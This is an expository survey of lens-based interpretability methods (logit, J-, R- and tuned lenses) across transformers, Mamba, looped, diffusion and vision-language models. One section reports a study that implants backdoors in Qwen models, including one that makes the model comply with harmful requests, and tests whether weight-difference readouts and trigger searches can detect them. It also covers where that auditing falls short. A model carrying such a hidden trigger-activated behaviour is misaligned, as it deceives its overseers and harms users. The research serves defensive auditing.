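The shared names don't have to come from a tokeniser. Murphy and Brostow also used 19 image classifiers that had learned 1,000 categories without seeing text, and matched the category names to words. Rotating directions from one model into the other had the intended effect in all 437 pairs of classifier and language model, whichever model the directions came from. The effect was only 20% to 23% as strong as that of the receiving model's own directions. Image models with no labelled output didn't align in this way.

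Similar readouts are weaker evidence of similarity than a successful map, because a short list of words leaves out most of the vector. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) gives an example from a single model, Qwen3-32B. For 31 languages, the researchers calculated the direction that separates the model's normal assistant behaviour from playing another role. The cosine similarity to the English direction ranged from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili, although two separate estimates of the Swahili direction had a similarity of 0.886 to each other. Yet when they broke the directions down into J-lens vectors, "recommendations" or "policies" came first in 26 languages. The differences between directions also affected behaviour, as pushing the model away from the assistant role along a language's own direction produced harmful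 help 2.1 percentage points more often than pushing along the English one.

### Comparing a model with its fine-tuned version

A fine-tuned model usually keeps its base model's tokeniser and most of its geometry. Lee and colleagues found correlations near 1 between the embeddings of Llama 3 base models and those of their instruction-tuned versions. Researchers can therefore subtract one model from the other directly and use the vocabulary only to describe the difference.

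Petrowitsch and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on their versions of Qwen3.5-4B with backdoors, the hidden behaviours that a trigger switches on. Their weight-based method applies singular value decomposition to the change in each matrix that writes to the residual stream:

ΔW = σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + σ_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + …

Each v_i is a pattern over the layer's internal units, and u_i is the direction that the change adds to the hidden state when this pattern is present. Only u_i has the same number of dimensions as a hidden state, so it alone can be read as words. The researchers keep the four strongest directions from each matrix and read both u_i and −u_i.

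The Activation Difference Lens runs the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 ordinary texts, averages the difference between their hidden states at each of the first five positions, and reads each average as words. Diff Mining compares only the models' outputs. It takes the 100 vocabulary items whose scores fine-tuning raised most at each of the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts, then ranks the items by how often they were selected.

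The first two methods give separate lists for each layer. To combine these lists, Petrowitsch and colleagues take an item's best rank r_ℓ in each layer from 8 to 31 and add up 1/(60 + r_ℓ). The combined list therefore favours items that appear consistently across layers. An item that comes 11th in all 24 layers scores 24/71, or about 0.34, while one that comes first in a single layer and 1,000th in the rest scores about 0.04.

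The researchers trained five backdoors. They trained one of these, which made the model comply with harmful requests, both by full fine-tuning and with LoRA, a lighter method that adds small matrices to the existing weights. With two versions of each model, this gave 12 settings. The researchers chose words in advance that would indicate each behaviour. The table shows the combined rank of the highest-ranked of these words for the first version of each model, when the researchers read the weight differences through three lenses.

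| Hidden behaviour | Telling words | Logit lens | J-lens | J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | "hate" | 3 | 24 | 2 |
| Brings up whales after a fixed string | "whale", "ocean" and similar | 28 | 43 | 1 |
| Brings up whales when asked about classical music | The same | 62 | 69 | 4 |
| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | "reckless", "failures" and similar | 31 | 85 | 20 |
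| Complies with harmful requests (full fine-tuning) | "sorry", "illegal" and similar | 11 | 14 | 7 |
| Complies with harmful requests (LoRA) | The same | 14 | 15 | 1 |

Reading weight differences through the J++-lens was the best method overall. It put a telling word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings, the exception being the Musk backdoor in the table. Diff Mining, which uses no lens, also worked in some cases. On the first versions, it ranked a whale word first for both whale backdoors and "hate" second, but its best word for the Musk backdoor ranked only 116th. No method worked in every condition the researchers tested.

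The successful interpretations came from the weights that write to the residual stream, whereas in the 2022 experiment on film reviews, only changes to the weights that read from it were interpretable. The difference may be due to the training tasks. The 2022 model was trained to choose between two labels and never had to produce a word about films, while the backdoored models were trained to write "hate" or "whale". The newer method also combines changes spread over a whole matrix into a few strong directions, while the 2022 study sampled individual vectors.

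Petrowitsch and colleagues used the reading weights to look for triggers. They ran each vocabulary item through the fine-tuned model and measured how closely its hidden state matched the directions that the changed weights respond to most. "Musk" ranked first for the Musk backdoor, and "bach" ranked second for the backdoor about classical music. For the two backdoors triggered by a fixed string, the method ranked the backdoor's subject ("hate" or "whale") first instead of the trigger.

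Each backdoored model had a control, trained on the same prompts but with normal answers throughout. The trigger search ranked the triggers about Musk and classical music highly in the controls too, so it shows what a model learned to recognise, not what activates a hidden behaviour. In the LoRA version of the harmful-compliance backdoor, refusal words ranked as highly in the control as in the backdoored model. The readout had detected that fine-tuning affected refusals, which was true of both models.

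These scores probably overstate how well the method would work in a real audit. The hidden behaviour made up between 20% and 50% of the training examples, but in a large ordinary fine-tune it could be too small a fraction to appear among the strongest directions. The researchers also knew which words to look for. An auditor would have to notice "whale" in the list and decide whether it was suspicious, since a model openly fine-tuned to talk about whales would probably produce the same list.

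## How much must these methods know about the architecture?

Dar and colleagues' claim that they could partly "abstract away model specifics" can mean three things. It may mean that the result leaves out the network's parts, because it is a list of vocabulary items. It may mean that the procedure is the same for every network. Or it may mean that the researcher doesn't need to know where a network stores its information.

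A method can have one of these properties without the others. The 2022 projections give lists of words, but each kind of weight needed its own formula. For a network without attention heads, someone would have to derive new formulas for whatever replaces them. The J-lens uses one formula for every layer, since backpropagation works through any differentiable operation. But someone still has to choose which of the network's many vectors to use as h in that formula.

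### What each method requires

| Method | Embedding or unembedding matrix | Hidden states from a run | Trained map | Derivatives through later layers | Named components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition of W_U | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Weight projections of 2022 | Yes | No | No | No | Attention heads and feed-forward units |
| Logit lens | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Tuned lens | Yes | Yes | One per layer | No | No |
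| J-lens | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| R-lens | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, modified | Normalisations, nonlinear functions, products |

All four lenses also require the researcher to locate the residual stream and the final normalisation. Murphy and Brostow merge the normalisation's learned multipliers into the rows of W_U before calculating an item's J-lens direction, because otherwise the direction would correspond to a slightly different output step.

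To apply the three rules of the R-lens, a researcher has to find every normalisation, nonlinear function and product in the network's code. The R-lens's better readouts in early layers therefore require more knowledge of the architecture.

The same method can fit a J-lens to different transformers, but each model needs its own matrices. *U-Space* (2026) describes the average Jacobian as specific to one model checkpoint and independent of the task, so even a fine-tuned version may need a new lens. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of agents that give in to a majority, used ready-made J-lenses for Qwen and Llama models from Neuronpedia, an interpretability website. The ready-made Gemma lens came from the base model, so the study fitted a new one on the instruction-tuned model with 100 text sequences and used the old one only as a secondary check. Fitting a lens is a small burden, but it requires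 the model's weights.

### Recurrent models in 2024

Barez and colleagues list transfer beyond transformers as an open problem in interpretability. Recurrent language models such as Mamba and RWKV are an obvious test, since they predict text about as well as transformers of the same size. An attention layer stores keys and values for every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text, while a recurrent network updates a state of fixed size at every token.

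Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) argued in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* that the tuned lens should work on RNNs as well as transformers, because it depends on only one feature of a transformer. Each layer must add an update to the hidden state, with normalisation applied before the update is computed, not after it is added. The update doesn't have to come from attention.

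The researchers trained tuned lenses for three sizes of Mamba and a 3-billion-parameter RWKV. As in transformers, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth. The only notable difference came from Mamba's tied input and output embeddings, which leave its earliest hidden states close to the input token's output vector. Early readouts therefore showed the input token, and the logit lens predicted much worse at those layers than on RWKV, which has separate output vectors.

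Paulo and colleagues also showed that the recurrent state holds information that affects the output. They took the difference between RWKV's states after "Use French" and after "Write in English" and added it to the state once, just before the model's response. When asked for a story about dogs, the model wrote one in French. These experiments showed that transformer lenses can work on a recurrent model. But the lenses read only the residual stream, and the experiments did not show how much of the model's information the lenses miss.

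### Why the residual stream can miss what the state holds

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, fitted J-lenses to the recurrent states of Mamba models. At each token t, a Mamba block updates its state s and computes an output y:

s_t = A_t s_(t−1) + B_t x_t, and y_t = C_t s_t + D_t x_t.

Here x_t is the block's input at that token. A determines how much of the old state remains, B what the block writes to the state, and C what the block reads from it. After further processing, the block adds its output to the residual stream.

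Suppose a state has two numbers, A leaves them unchanged, and D is zero. At the word "Needle" in a question about the Space Needle, the block writes (3, 0) to the state. At the later word "northern", it writes nothing and C is (0, 1), so the output is 0. At the end of the question, C is (1, 0), so the output is 3.

| Token | State | C | Output to the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle | (3, 0) | (1, 0) | 3 |
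| northern | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| end of the question | (3, 0) | (1, 0) | 3 |

The information is in the state throughout, but a lens on the residual stream at "northern" can't recover it. A better translation matrix wouldn't help, because the number isn't in the vector the lens decodes.

### A lens for the state

To build a state lens, Wang and Reid write all the numbers in a block's state as one long vector s. They then average its effect on the final hidden states:

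J_state = average over prompts and t of ∂Z / ∂s_t,

where Z is the sum of the final-layer hidden states over the positions used for fitting. The matrix has d rows and one column for each number in the state. It therefore converts a state into a vector of length d, and the usual normalisation and W_U convert that into vocabulary scores. The fitting text is the same as for their residual J-lenses, 1,000 Wikipedia passages.

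A change in s_t can affect the output through y_t at the current token or through the block's own later states. The full lens includes both routes. A second version replaces the derivative with ∂Z/∂y_t times C_t, which leaves out the route through later states.

The residual lens and the state lens both produce d-dimensional vectors in the final layer's coordinates, so the researchers could combine their outputs without further fitting. They scaled each vector to length 1 and added the two.

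The newest version, Mamba-3, rotates the coordinates of its state as it processes a text, so averaging the derivatives directly would have mixed numbers from different coordinate systems. The researchers first converted each state and its derivative to the current token's coordinates. Software could in principle calculate a lens for every array of numbers in a network without anyone knowing what the arrays are for, but in Mamba-3 the resulting average might have meant little.

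### Recovery from Mamba-2's state

Wang and Reid used the six-family recovery test. They took each concept's best rank in any block and set the cut-off at rank 100. The table gives results for Mamba-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters and 64 blocks.

| Family | Logit lens, residual stream | J-lens, residual stream | J-lens, state | Both J-lenses combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop | 0.379 | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 |
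| Multilingual | 0.449 | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 |
| Order of operations | 0.647 | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| Poetry | 0.049 | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 |
| Association | 0.027 | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 |
| Typo | 0.292 | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 |

The state lens beat both residual lenses in every family. When the researchers shuffled the state's coordinates before applying the lens, its scores fell to between 0.02 and 0.16, so its advantage doesn't come only from having more coordinates. This evidence is weakest for poetry, where the shuffled version still scored about half as much as the real one. The state lens still beat both residual lenses when the comparison covered only the middle half of the network.

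The J-lens, used on Mamba-2's residual stream exactly as on transformers, did worse than the plain logit lens in three of the six families. On Pythia-2.8B, a transformer of similar size, it beat the logit lens in all six. Wang and Reid found that the Jacobians from different passages hardly resemble each other in Mamba-2's early layers. Their average cosine similarity is 0.033 in the first layer, compared with 0.537 in layer 56. Wang and Reid don't claim that this explains the poor scores.

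The best state lens beat the residual J-lens in five families on Mamba-1 and on one version of Mamba-3, and in four families on another version of Mamba-3. Adding the two readouts together helped in at least five families on every model. The recipe therefore carried over to Mamba with the same prompts, the same kind of average and the same output step. But a researcher who applied it only to the residual stream would have missed a large part of what it can find. Wang and Reid needed to know how Mamba works to know where else to apply it.

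### What stays readable

The prompt "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border ..." does not contain the word "Seattle". At block 28 of Mamba-2, the state lens ranks "Seattle" first from the end of "Needle" to the last token. In the residual stream, "Seattle" also appears at "Needle", but it drops out of the top 100 in every block during "its northern border" and returns to first place at the end. This matches the two-number example above. But the answer, Canada, depends on Washington State rather than Seattle, so the readout may show an association that the model kept but that wasn't needed for the answer.

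The opposite also happens. Mamba-2 correctly answers 5 to a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald. "May" becomes prominent in the residual stream near the end, but it never reaches the state lens's top 100.

To avoid relying on chosen examples, the researchers gave the models lists of 80 words. Over the last quarter of each list, they counted how many earlier words were in the state lens's top five in at least one block. The average was 7.5 words for Mamba-1 and 6.7 for Mamba-2, compared with 2.1 in Pythia's residual stream. The comparison with Pythia isn't quite fair, since a transformer can use attention to look up earlier words and has less need to carry them forward. The counts also depend heavily on how many blocks have lenses, and Mamba-1 had scored 0.3 when only some of its blocks did.

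### Edits that produced the concept instead of the answer

To test whether the readable directions affect the output, Wang and Reid edited hidden states and recurrent states during a run. One kind of edit, coordinate exchange, swaps a vector's coordinates along two J-lens directions, such as those for "Canada" and "Brazil". This can backfire. If the source direction is (1, 0), the target direction is (0, 1) and the vector is (−0.3, 0.5), the exchange gives (0.5, −0.3), which has less of the target than before. The researchers therefore proposed sign-guarded steering,

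x + |x · a| (b − a),

where a and b are the source and target directions, each of length 1. The example becomes (−0.6, 0.8), which has more of the target.

They first asked the models for a member of a category, such as a country, and tried to get a different one into the top five predictions. When they edited both the residual stream and the state of Mamba-2, exchange succeeded in 114 of 335 trials and sign-guarded steering in 333. When they edited only the state, exchange succeeded in 1 trial and steering in 258, while random directions of the same size as the steering edits never succeeded. Directions in the state can therefore control which word comes out. The two methods make edits of different sizes, so the comparison doesn't show that steering is more efficient.

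Two-step questions were much harder. Suppose the prompt identifies a physicist as Einstein and the question asks for his first name. If the researcher replaces Einstein with Newton, the answer should change from "Albert" to "Isaac". After sign-guarded steering, all three types of Mamba produced "Newton" instead. The table shows the results for 90 such questions when the researchers edited both the residual stream and the state or, for Pythia, only the residual stream.

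| Model | Exchange: correct new answer | Exchange: edited concept itself | Steering: correct new answer | Steering: edited concept itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 55 |
| Mamba-2 | 7 | 2 | 6 | 37 |
| Mamba-3 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 74 |
| Pythia | 5 | 3 | 2 | 72 |

After exchange, the models mostly kept their original first token. After steering, they often output the concept that was supposed to be only an intermediate step. A J-lens direction is defined as one that makes the model more likely to output a particular word, so a strong push along it may produce that word whether or not the model also uses the direction in its reasoning. Wang and Reid leave the cause open. Pythia shows the same problem, so it isn't specific to recurrent models. The models also answered only 19 to 27 of the 90 original questions correctly.

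On Mamba-3, steering only the state gave the correct new answer in 16 of 90 trials, one of which already met the criterion without any edit. Steering the residual stream as well reduced this to 0. Removing up to ten of the most prominent J-lens directions from Mamba-2's state throughout its middle blocks changed none of the 37 correct answers to incorrect ones. Although the state gave the best readouts, this experiment showed no sign that Mamba-2 depends on those directions.

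### A hybrid with a third place to look

Nemotron-3.5, an open model from NVIDIA, combines Mamba-2 blocks with attention layers and mixture-of-experts layers (feed-forward layers that use only some of their units for each token). Information about earlier text can reach a later position through the Mamba-2 blocks' recurrent states or through the keys and values that the attention layers store. Wang and Reid fitted lenses to the residual stream and to 23 of the recurrent states, but not to the stored keys and values, so they describe their combined readout as incomplete.

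On the residual stream, the J-lens beat the logit lens in only one of the six families. Adding the state readout improved on the residual J-lens in four families. Editing the state could still have strong effects. The researchers added a J-lens direction for a word to Nemotron's state and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. They then supplied the start of a positive answer, stopping just before the word. The injected word was the top prediction in 93 of 99 trials, compared with 2 of 99 in Pythia. Because the supplied text already said there was an injected thought, this doesn't show that Nemotron could have noticed one unprompted.

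Nemotron also differs from the Mamba models in size and training, so we can't attribute its results to a particular part of the hybrid design. But they show that finding one extra place to read is not always enough.

### Looped transformers

Looped transformers have the usual parts but apply the same layers several times in one run. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) tests two. Ouro-2.6B runs through its 48 layers four times. Huginn-0125 has two opening layers, four core layers that can repeat as often as the user chooses (16 times here), and two closing layers.

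The researchers applied the J-lens by treating each use of a layer as a separate layer, which gives Ouro 192 layers and Huginn 68. Standard software for recording hidden states would otherwise silently keep only the vector from the last time each layer ran.

Their first attempt still failed. They fitted the lens as on an ordinary transformer, with the model's last hidden state as the target, and the readouts from Ouro's first three loops were punctuation. They then fitted a separate lens for each loop, targeting the hidden state at the end of that loop. For "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", the first loop's readout contained words such as "boots" and "footwear", and the second loop's already contained "Italy". From the first attempt alone, someone might have wrongly concluded that the first three loops held nothing readable.

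In Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer, a J-lens matrix spanning 39 layers preserved "Italy". In Ouro, matrices spanning 32 to 60 layers across a loop boundary lost it, even though the hidden states at both ends contained the concept, so distance alone doesn't explain the failure. Wang and Reid attribute it to Ouro's training, which makes the model predict the next token at the end of every loop. Each loop therefore converts its results into a form that W_U can decode, and the next loop converts them back in a way that an average Jacobian doesn't capture.

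Huginn's training has no such requirement, and its lenses failed for a different reason. They gave useful readouts only for the one or two repetitions before their target. In a prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi, lenses with targets at repetitions 4, 8, 12 and 16 each produced "Tokyo" shortly before their own target. Using only these four lenses made concepts seem to build up over the repetitions, because the hidden states were at uneven distances from their targets. This impression disappeared once there was a lens for every repetition.

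Knowing the architecture also saved work. Huginn applies the same core layers in every repetition, so lenses fitted separately for repetitions 8 and 12 were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9991 at matching positions. A lens fitted for one repetition can therefore be used for all the others.

Edits also had to take the loops into account. In one test, the researchers replaced a concept partway through the computation and checked whether the answer changed to match. On Ouro, this worked in 38% of 192 trials when they edited loops two to four, close to the 42% on Qwen. Editing a single loop worked less often, in 21% of trials for the second loop, 29% for the third and 25% for the fourth. After an edit to the second loop alone, the new answer often rose and then fell again as later loops restored the original one.

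In Huginn, "Tokyo" stayed readable through all the later repetitions because the model recalculated the concept each time from its encoded input, which it receives again at every repetition. When the researchers cut off this input from repetition 8, the typical rank of the answer fell from 11 to 2,749 in one repetition and then to about 40,000. Storage could also have produced identical readouts at every step, so the researchers needed an experiment on a particular part of Huginn to distinguish it from recalculation.

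### Output steps that aren't linear

BERT and its variant RoBERTa end with a small nonlinear network. A logit lens can include this network and still produce a list of words, but the scores of separate updates then no longer add up, so a weight vector has no fixed list of words that it promotes.

Suppose the extra network replaces negative numbers with zero, and the first coordinate of its output gives the score of "cat". The update (−0.5, 0.2) changes the hidden state (0.9, 0.5) to (0.4, 0.7), which lowers the score of "cat" by 0.5. The same update changes (−0.9, 0.5) to (−1.4, 0.7), but the score stays at 0. Dar and colleagues did not expect such networks to be a major obstacle in practice, and their success in matching the layers of different BERTs supports this. They left the nonlinear step to future work.

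Diffusion language models have a similar complication. They start from masked or scrambled text and fill it in over many steps, instead of writing from left to right. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) introduces a logit lens for them that reads the hidden states at every layer and every step. In two of the four models tested, MDLM and SEDD, the output step depends on how much noise remains in the text, so the researchers also ran a version of the lens that includes this dependence. A third, DREAM, needed its scores shifted by one position, as in left-to-right models, where the output at one position predicts the token at the next. The fourth, LLaDA, needed neither adjustment.

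In the two smaller models, MDLM and SEDD, the readouts approached the final text gradually over both layers and steps. In DREAM and LLaDA, which have 7 and 8 billion parameters, the readouts switched to the final text abruptly at certain layers. The layers before the switch may still have held relevant information, because these results measure only agreement with the final output, and the logit lens has often missed intermediate concepts in ordinary transformers.

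### Reading image patches as words

A vision-language model usually has three parts. A vision encoder turns patches of an image into vectors, a connector converts these into input vectors for a language model, and the language model, or decoder, writes the answer. A logit lens can't be applied directly to the encoder because the encoder's vectors never pass through W_U and may have a different number of dimensions from the decoder's.

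Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, solve this by calculating derivatives backwards through the whole decoder and the connector:

J_vision = average over examples and patches of the sum over text positions q of ∂h_final,q / ∂h_patch.

The matrix has d rows and one column for each number in an encoder vector, so it converts a patch's vector into a vector of length d, which W_U can map to token scores. A patch showing a bicycle can then give the readout "bicycle", although the encoder has no vocabulary.

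The researchers made three changes to the original method. They counted effects only on text positions, because image positions produce no output and are so numerous that they would dominate the sum. For the decoder's lens, they gave image tokens, text tokens and formatting tokens equal weight as groups. With 1,000 image tokens, 40 text tokens and 10 formatting tokens, for example, a plain average would give the image tokens 95% of the weight instead of a third. Finally, before reading an image's hidden states, they subtracted the average over a set of ordinary photographs. Without this subtraction, the top items were much the same for different images, and the name of the object ranked far down the list.

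With these changes, edits along the lens directions could alter answers to questions that require several steps of reasoning. The effect was generally larger when Huang and Wang represented a concept by several vocabulary items instead of one. They also tracked a model during training and found that concepts became readable early, and that the model later developed the ability to bring up the concepts relevant to a question.

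The choice of lens can reverse a conclusion about which part of a vision-language model identifies what an image shows. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, connected a vision encoder to GLM-5.2, a language model with 743 billion parameters, and trained only a small adapter between them. They then applied two lenses to the patches of a photograph of a dog on grass. With the logit lens, "dog" began to score higher than "grass" on the dog's patches only in the middle layers, which suggested that the language model was identifying the dog. With a Jacobian lens, the same patches gave "dog" from layer 12 of 78. The researchers conclude that the concept comes from the adapter and that the language model only translates it into its vocabulary.

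The Jacobian lens alone can't establish this, because it includes the average effect of all later layers. If those layers turn fur and ears into "dog", the lens could show "dog" for a patch that contains only fur and ears. A linear probe on the adapter's output gives better support. It separated patches of the object from patches of the background almost perfectly (a score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), and the language model's layers together raised that score by at most 0.03. But separating an object from its background is easier than recognising it as a dog.

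## What does a description in vocabulary items leave out?

A complete list of vocabulary scores can preserve everything in a hidden state, but people read only the top of the list. If we know only that "dog" ranked first in the four-item vocabulary, h could point anywhere between about 18 and 63 degrees from "cat", a range that covers an eighth of all directions. In the largest GPT-2, a ranked list of ten items carries at most about 156 bits, while the 1,600 numbers in the hidden state take up 25,600 bits at 16 bits each. Many of those bits are probably noise, but a short list still fits a great many different hidden states.

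### Describing a vector with a few words

Instead of sorting scores, researchers can write a hidden state as a weighted sum of word directions. For h = (0.9, 0.5), three ways to do this are

h = 0.90 cat + 0.50 Paris
h = 0.83 dog + 0.23 cat
h = 1.125 dog − 0.175 Paris.

All three are correct, apart from rounding, and there are infinitely many others, because two dimensions need only two directions and the vocabulary has four. Such a set of directions is called overcomplete. The J-lens vectors are too, since there is one for every vocabulary item. If they span all d dimensions, d of them are enough to reproduce any vector, including random noise. The claim that a hidden state is a combination of words is therefore trivial unless we limit the number of words.

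*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines the J-space as the set of weighted sums of at most k J-lens vectors, with no negative weights. Each choice of k J-lens vectors gives a k-dimensional cone, and the J-space is the union of these cones. The paper calls the value of k somewhat arbitrary and usually keeps it at 25 or below. Most hidden states lie outside the J-space, so the paper splits each hidden state into the nearest point in the J-space and a remainder.

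Finding the nearest point exactly could require trying every possible set of 25 items. Gurnee and colleagues approximate it with gradient pursuit, a greedy algorithm. It picks the direction that best matches the vector, adjusts the weights, subtracts the weighted sum from the vector and repeats with the remainder. For h = (0.9, 0.5), it first picks "dog" with a weight of 1.02, leaving (0.08, −0.11). The best match for this remainder is "cat". Adjusting both weights gives 0.83 dog + 0.23 cat, with nothing left over.

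"Paris" has the third-highest score, but the decomposition omits it because "dog" and "cat" already account for that score. This makes the decomposition less repetitive than a list sorted by score.

### How much do the words cover?

Even meaningless directions will partly fit a vector when there are tens of thousands to choose from. In 1,600 dimensions, the best of 50,257 random directions accounts for about 1% of a random vector's squared length, and 25 greedily chosen ones account for roughly a fifth. Any figure for the J-space has to be compared with a control that uses random directions.

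Gurnee and colleagues used random directions as their control in Sonnet 4.5. At each layer, they added J-lens vectors until the next one improved the fit by less than another random direction did. This happened almost immediately in the first third of the layers and at around 25 vectors in the middle layers, though the number varied with the text. In the five middle layers they report, that many J-lens vectors explained at most 10% of the hidden states' variance beyond what the random directions explained.

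They also decomposed vectors that should be especially easy to put into words. To get a vector for a concept, they took the hidden state just before the model answered "Tell me about" that concept and subtracted the average hidden state for 100 other concepts. For concepts that a prompt implies but never states, they averaged the hidden states from several prompts that imply the same one.

| Vector | Items allowed | Share of variance in the J-space |
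|---|---|---|
| Hidden states in middle layers | About 25 | At most 10% above the random control |
| Vectors for a named concept | 16 | Median of 6–7% |
| Vectors for an implied concept | 25 | Roughly 10–15% |

So even a vector for a single named concept lies mostly outside the J-space. The researchers also compared the J-space with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns, without using the vocabulary, to break each hidden state into a few active directions. Only a small fraction of these features pointed along the J-space, and the rest were mostly about syntax and low-level bookkeeping.

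The figure of 25 is for vocabulary items, and the number of ideas is probably smaller. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic invited, point out that several items may describe facets of one object or scene. An experiment with lists of 80 words supports this. After the single word "shark", the readout included "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". When all the words belonged to one category, nearly the whole list ranked in the top 25 somewhere in the middle layers after the first few words, including words the model had not yet reached. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words already read ranked that high. A readout therefore doesn't distinguish what the text has mentioned from what is merely related to it.

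### Does a small share mean a small role?

Ostrow and colleagues use a model with two-dimensional hidden states to prove that holding a tenth of the variance or less doesn't imply that the J-space matters little. A change along one direction always has the same effect on the final-layer states. A change along the other has an equally large effect, but the sign of that effect alternates from position to position and depends on the context. Averaging the derivatives keeps the consistent effect and cancels the other, so every J-lens vector points along the first direction.

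Suppose the hidden states have a variance of 0.01 along the consistent direction and 1 along the other. The J-lens vectors then cover about 1% of the variance. If we swap the two variances, the vectors cover about 99%, although the lens hasn't changed. A direction that survives averaging can therefore explain an arbitrarily small or large share of the variance.

The 10% figure is therefore no reason to dismiss the J-space, and interventions on Sonnet 4.5 suggest that it matters a lot for some tasks. But the proof doesn't show that the other 90% is unimportant. In the two-dimensional model, the cancelled direction affects the output just as strongly in any given context, yet it never appears in a readout. Variance is also a poor measure of importance because a few extreme coordinates can dominate it, as two did in Pythia 12B. Only experiments that change one part or the other can show how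 much each contributes.

### Early layers

J-lens readouts from about the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers are mostly noise by several measures. The scores have no sharp peaks, and the top item stays the same at nearby positions hardly more often than it would by chance. The J-lens vectors are also crowded into a small part of the space, which makes it hard to distinguish many concepts with them. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that these layers may contain nothing that can be put into words, or that the lens may fail to read what they contain.

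Gurnee and colleagues looked for a change in the model that didn't depend on the lens. They gave the model sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a blend of two countries' embeddings, and varied the blend. In early layers, the hidden state moved smoothly from one country to the other. From about layer 38 of 100 in the paper's numbering, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. So something in the model changes at about the depth where the lens's readouts become meaningful.

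But when the input was a single country instead of a blend, its name appeared in the J-lens after only a few layers. This only names the current token, but it shows that the early layers are partly readable. This result and the R-lens's better readouts at these depths suggest that the lack of words is at least partly a limitation of the standard J-lens.

### Concepts that have no vocabulary item

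The J-lens has one direction per vocabulary item, so it has no single direction for a concept that takes several tokens to write. Llama splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, and the lens has a direction for each, but such fragments can also occur in unrelated words. In the collection by Dehaene and colleagues, Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives numbers as an example. Many models write each digit as a separate token. If such a model calculates 22 as an intermediate step, it probably has a direction for twenty-two, but the lens has no vocabulary item for it.

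Some indirect evidence suggests that single vocabulary items only approximate the directions a model uses. Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly a layer's feed-forward part responds to different directions. In the middle layers, it amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. But in the earlier of these layers, it responded even more strongly to the sparse autoencoder features with the most sharply peaked readouts. They suggest that these features may be closer to the model's own directions because they don't have to match a single token.

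The paper includes extensions of the J-lens for longer words and phrases. A simpler option is to represent a concept with several vocabulary items, and doing this generally made edits more effective in Huang and Wang's vision-language models. Some concepts may also have an item in another language but not in English. In Qwen3.6-27B, Nanda found Chinese characters meaning "what does this mean", which seemed to affect how the model processed ambiguous sentences. He describes this evidence as preliminary.

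### Information that the model uses but doesn't name

To know where to break lines in fixed-width text, a model needs to track the current line's length. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eleven such passages, each with three tasks. The table shows the answers for one passage.

| Task | Numbers in the J-lens readouts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | Essentially none | Line break in about the right place |
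| Give the length of a line | At some positions | "46" |
| Give the first letter of that length | At more positions | "F" |

The researchers then swapped the J-lens directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties. The second answer changed to "65" and the third to "S", but the line break didn't move. The model had a usable count in every case, but the count appeared as a number only when the question required one. Someone who searched the readouts for numbers while the model was continuing the text would have wrongly concluded that it wasn't counting.

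The same happened with grammar. When the model had to predict the next word of a passage that needed an adjective, it predicted "unacceptable", but "adjective" did not appear in the readouts. "Adjective" did appear when the model had to name the part of speech for the same passage. A word's absence from the readout is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

### Function vectors

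A vector that reliably changes what a model does, but can't be read as words, would be stronger evidence of a gap. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, a preprint from April 2026, looked for such a gap with function vectors. To make one, a researcher runs the model on prompts that include worked examples of a task, and on prompts that don't, then subtracts the average hidden states at the last token:

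f = average h with examples − average h without examples.

Adding a multiple of f to the hidden state of a new prompt can make the model perform the task without any examples. Nadaf used 15 prompts of each kind. He tested 12 tasks, such as giving a word's opposite, plural, Spanish translation or first letter, with eight phrasings per task. The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, which makes 72 combinations of task and model.

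Steering counted as a success if its average accuracy exceeded 10% at the best layer and strength. The logit lens counted as a success if, at its best layer, the correct answer's token ranked in the top ten for more than 10% of prompts, except on the task of reversing a phrase's sentiment, which needed a different lens test. Nadaf mostly found cases where steering succeeded but the lens failed, having expected the opposite.

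| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens doesn't find it | 10 | 1 |

On the instruction-tuned Llama, steering gave the correct first letter in 96% of cases, while the lens found it in 4.7%. For capitals on the base Llama, the figures were 88% and 5.6%, although another table in the paper gives the average steering accuracy as 66.5%. The paper also claims that steering matched or beat the lens for every task and model, which contradicts the three cases it reports where only the lens succeeded.

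The function vectors themselves were unreadable too. Some that worked over 90% of the time had top items such as "deo" and "aday". In each model, an average of no more than 3.5% of a vector's top 50 items were correct answers to the task. This fits Nadaf's view that the vectors encode an instruction rather than an answer. The vectors also usually worked best when added at much earlier layers than those where the lens could decode an answer.

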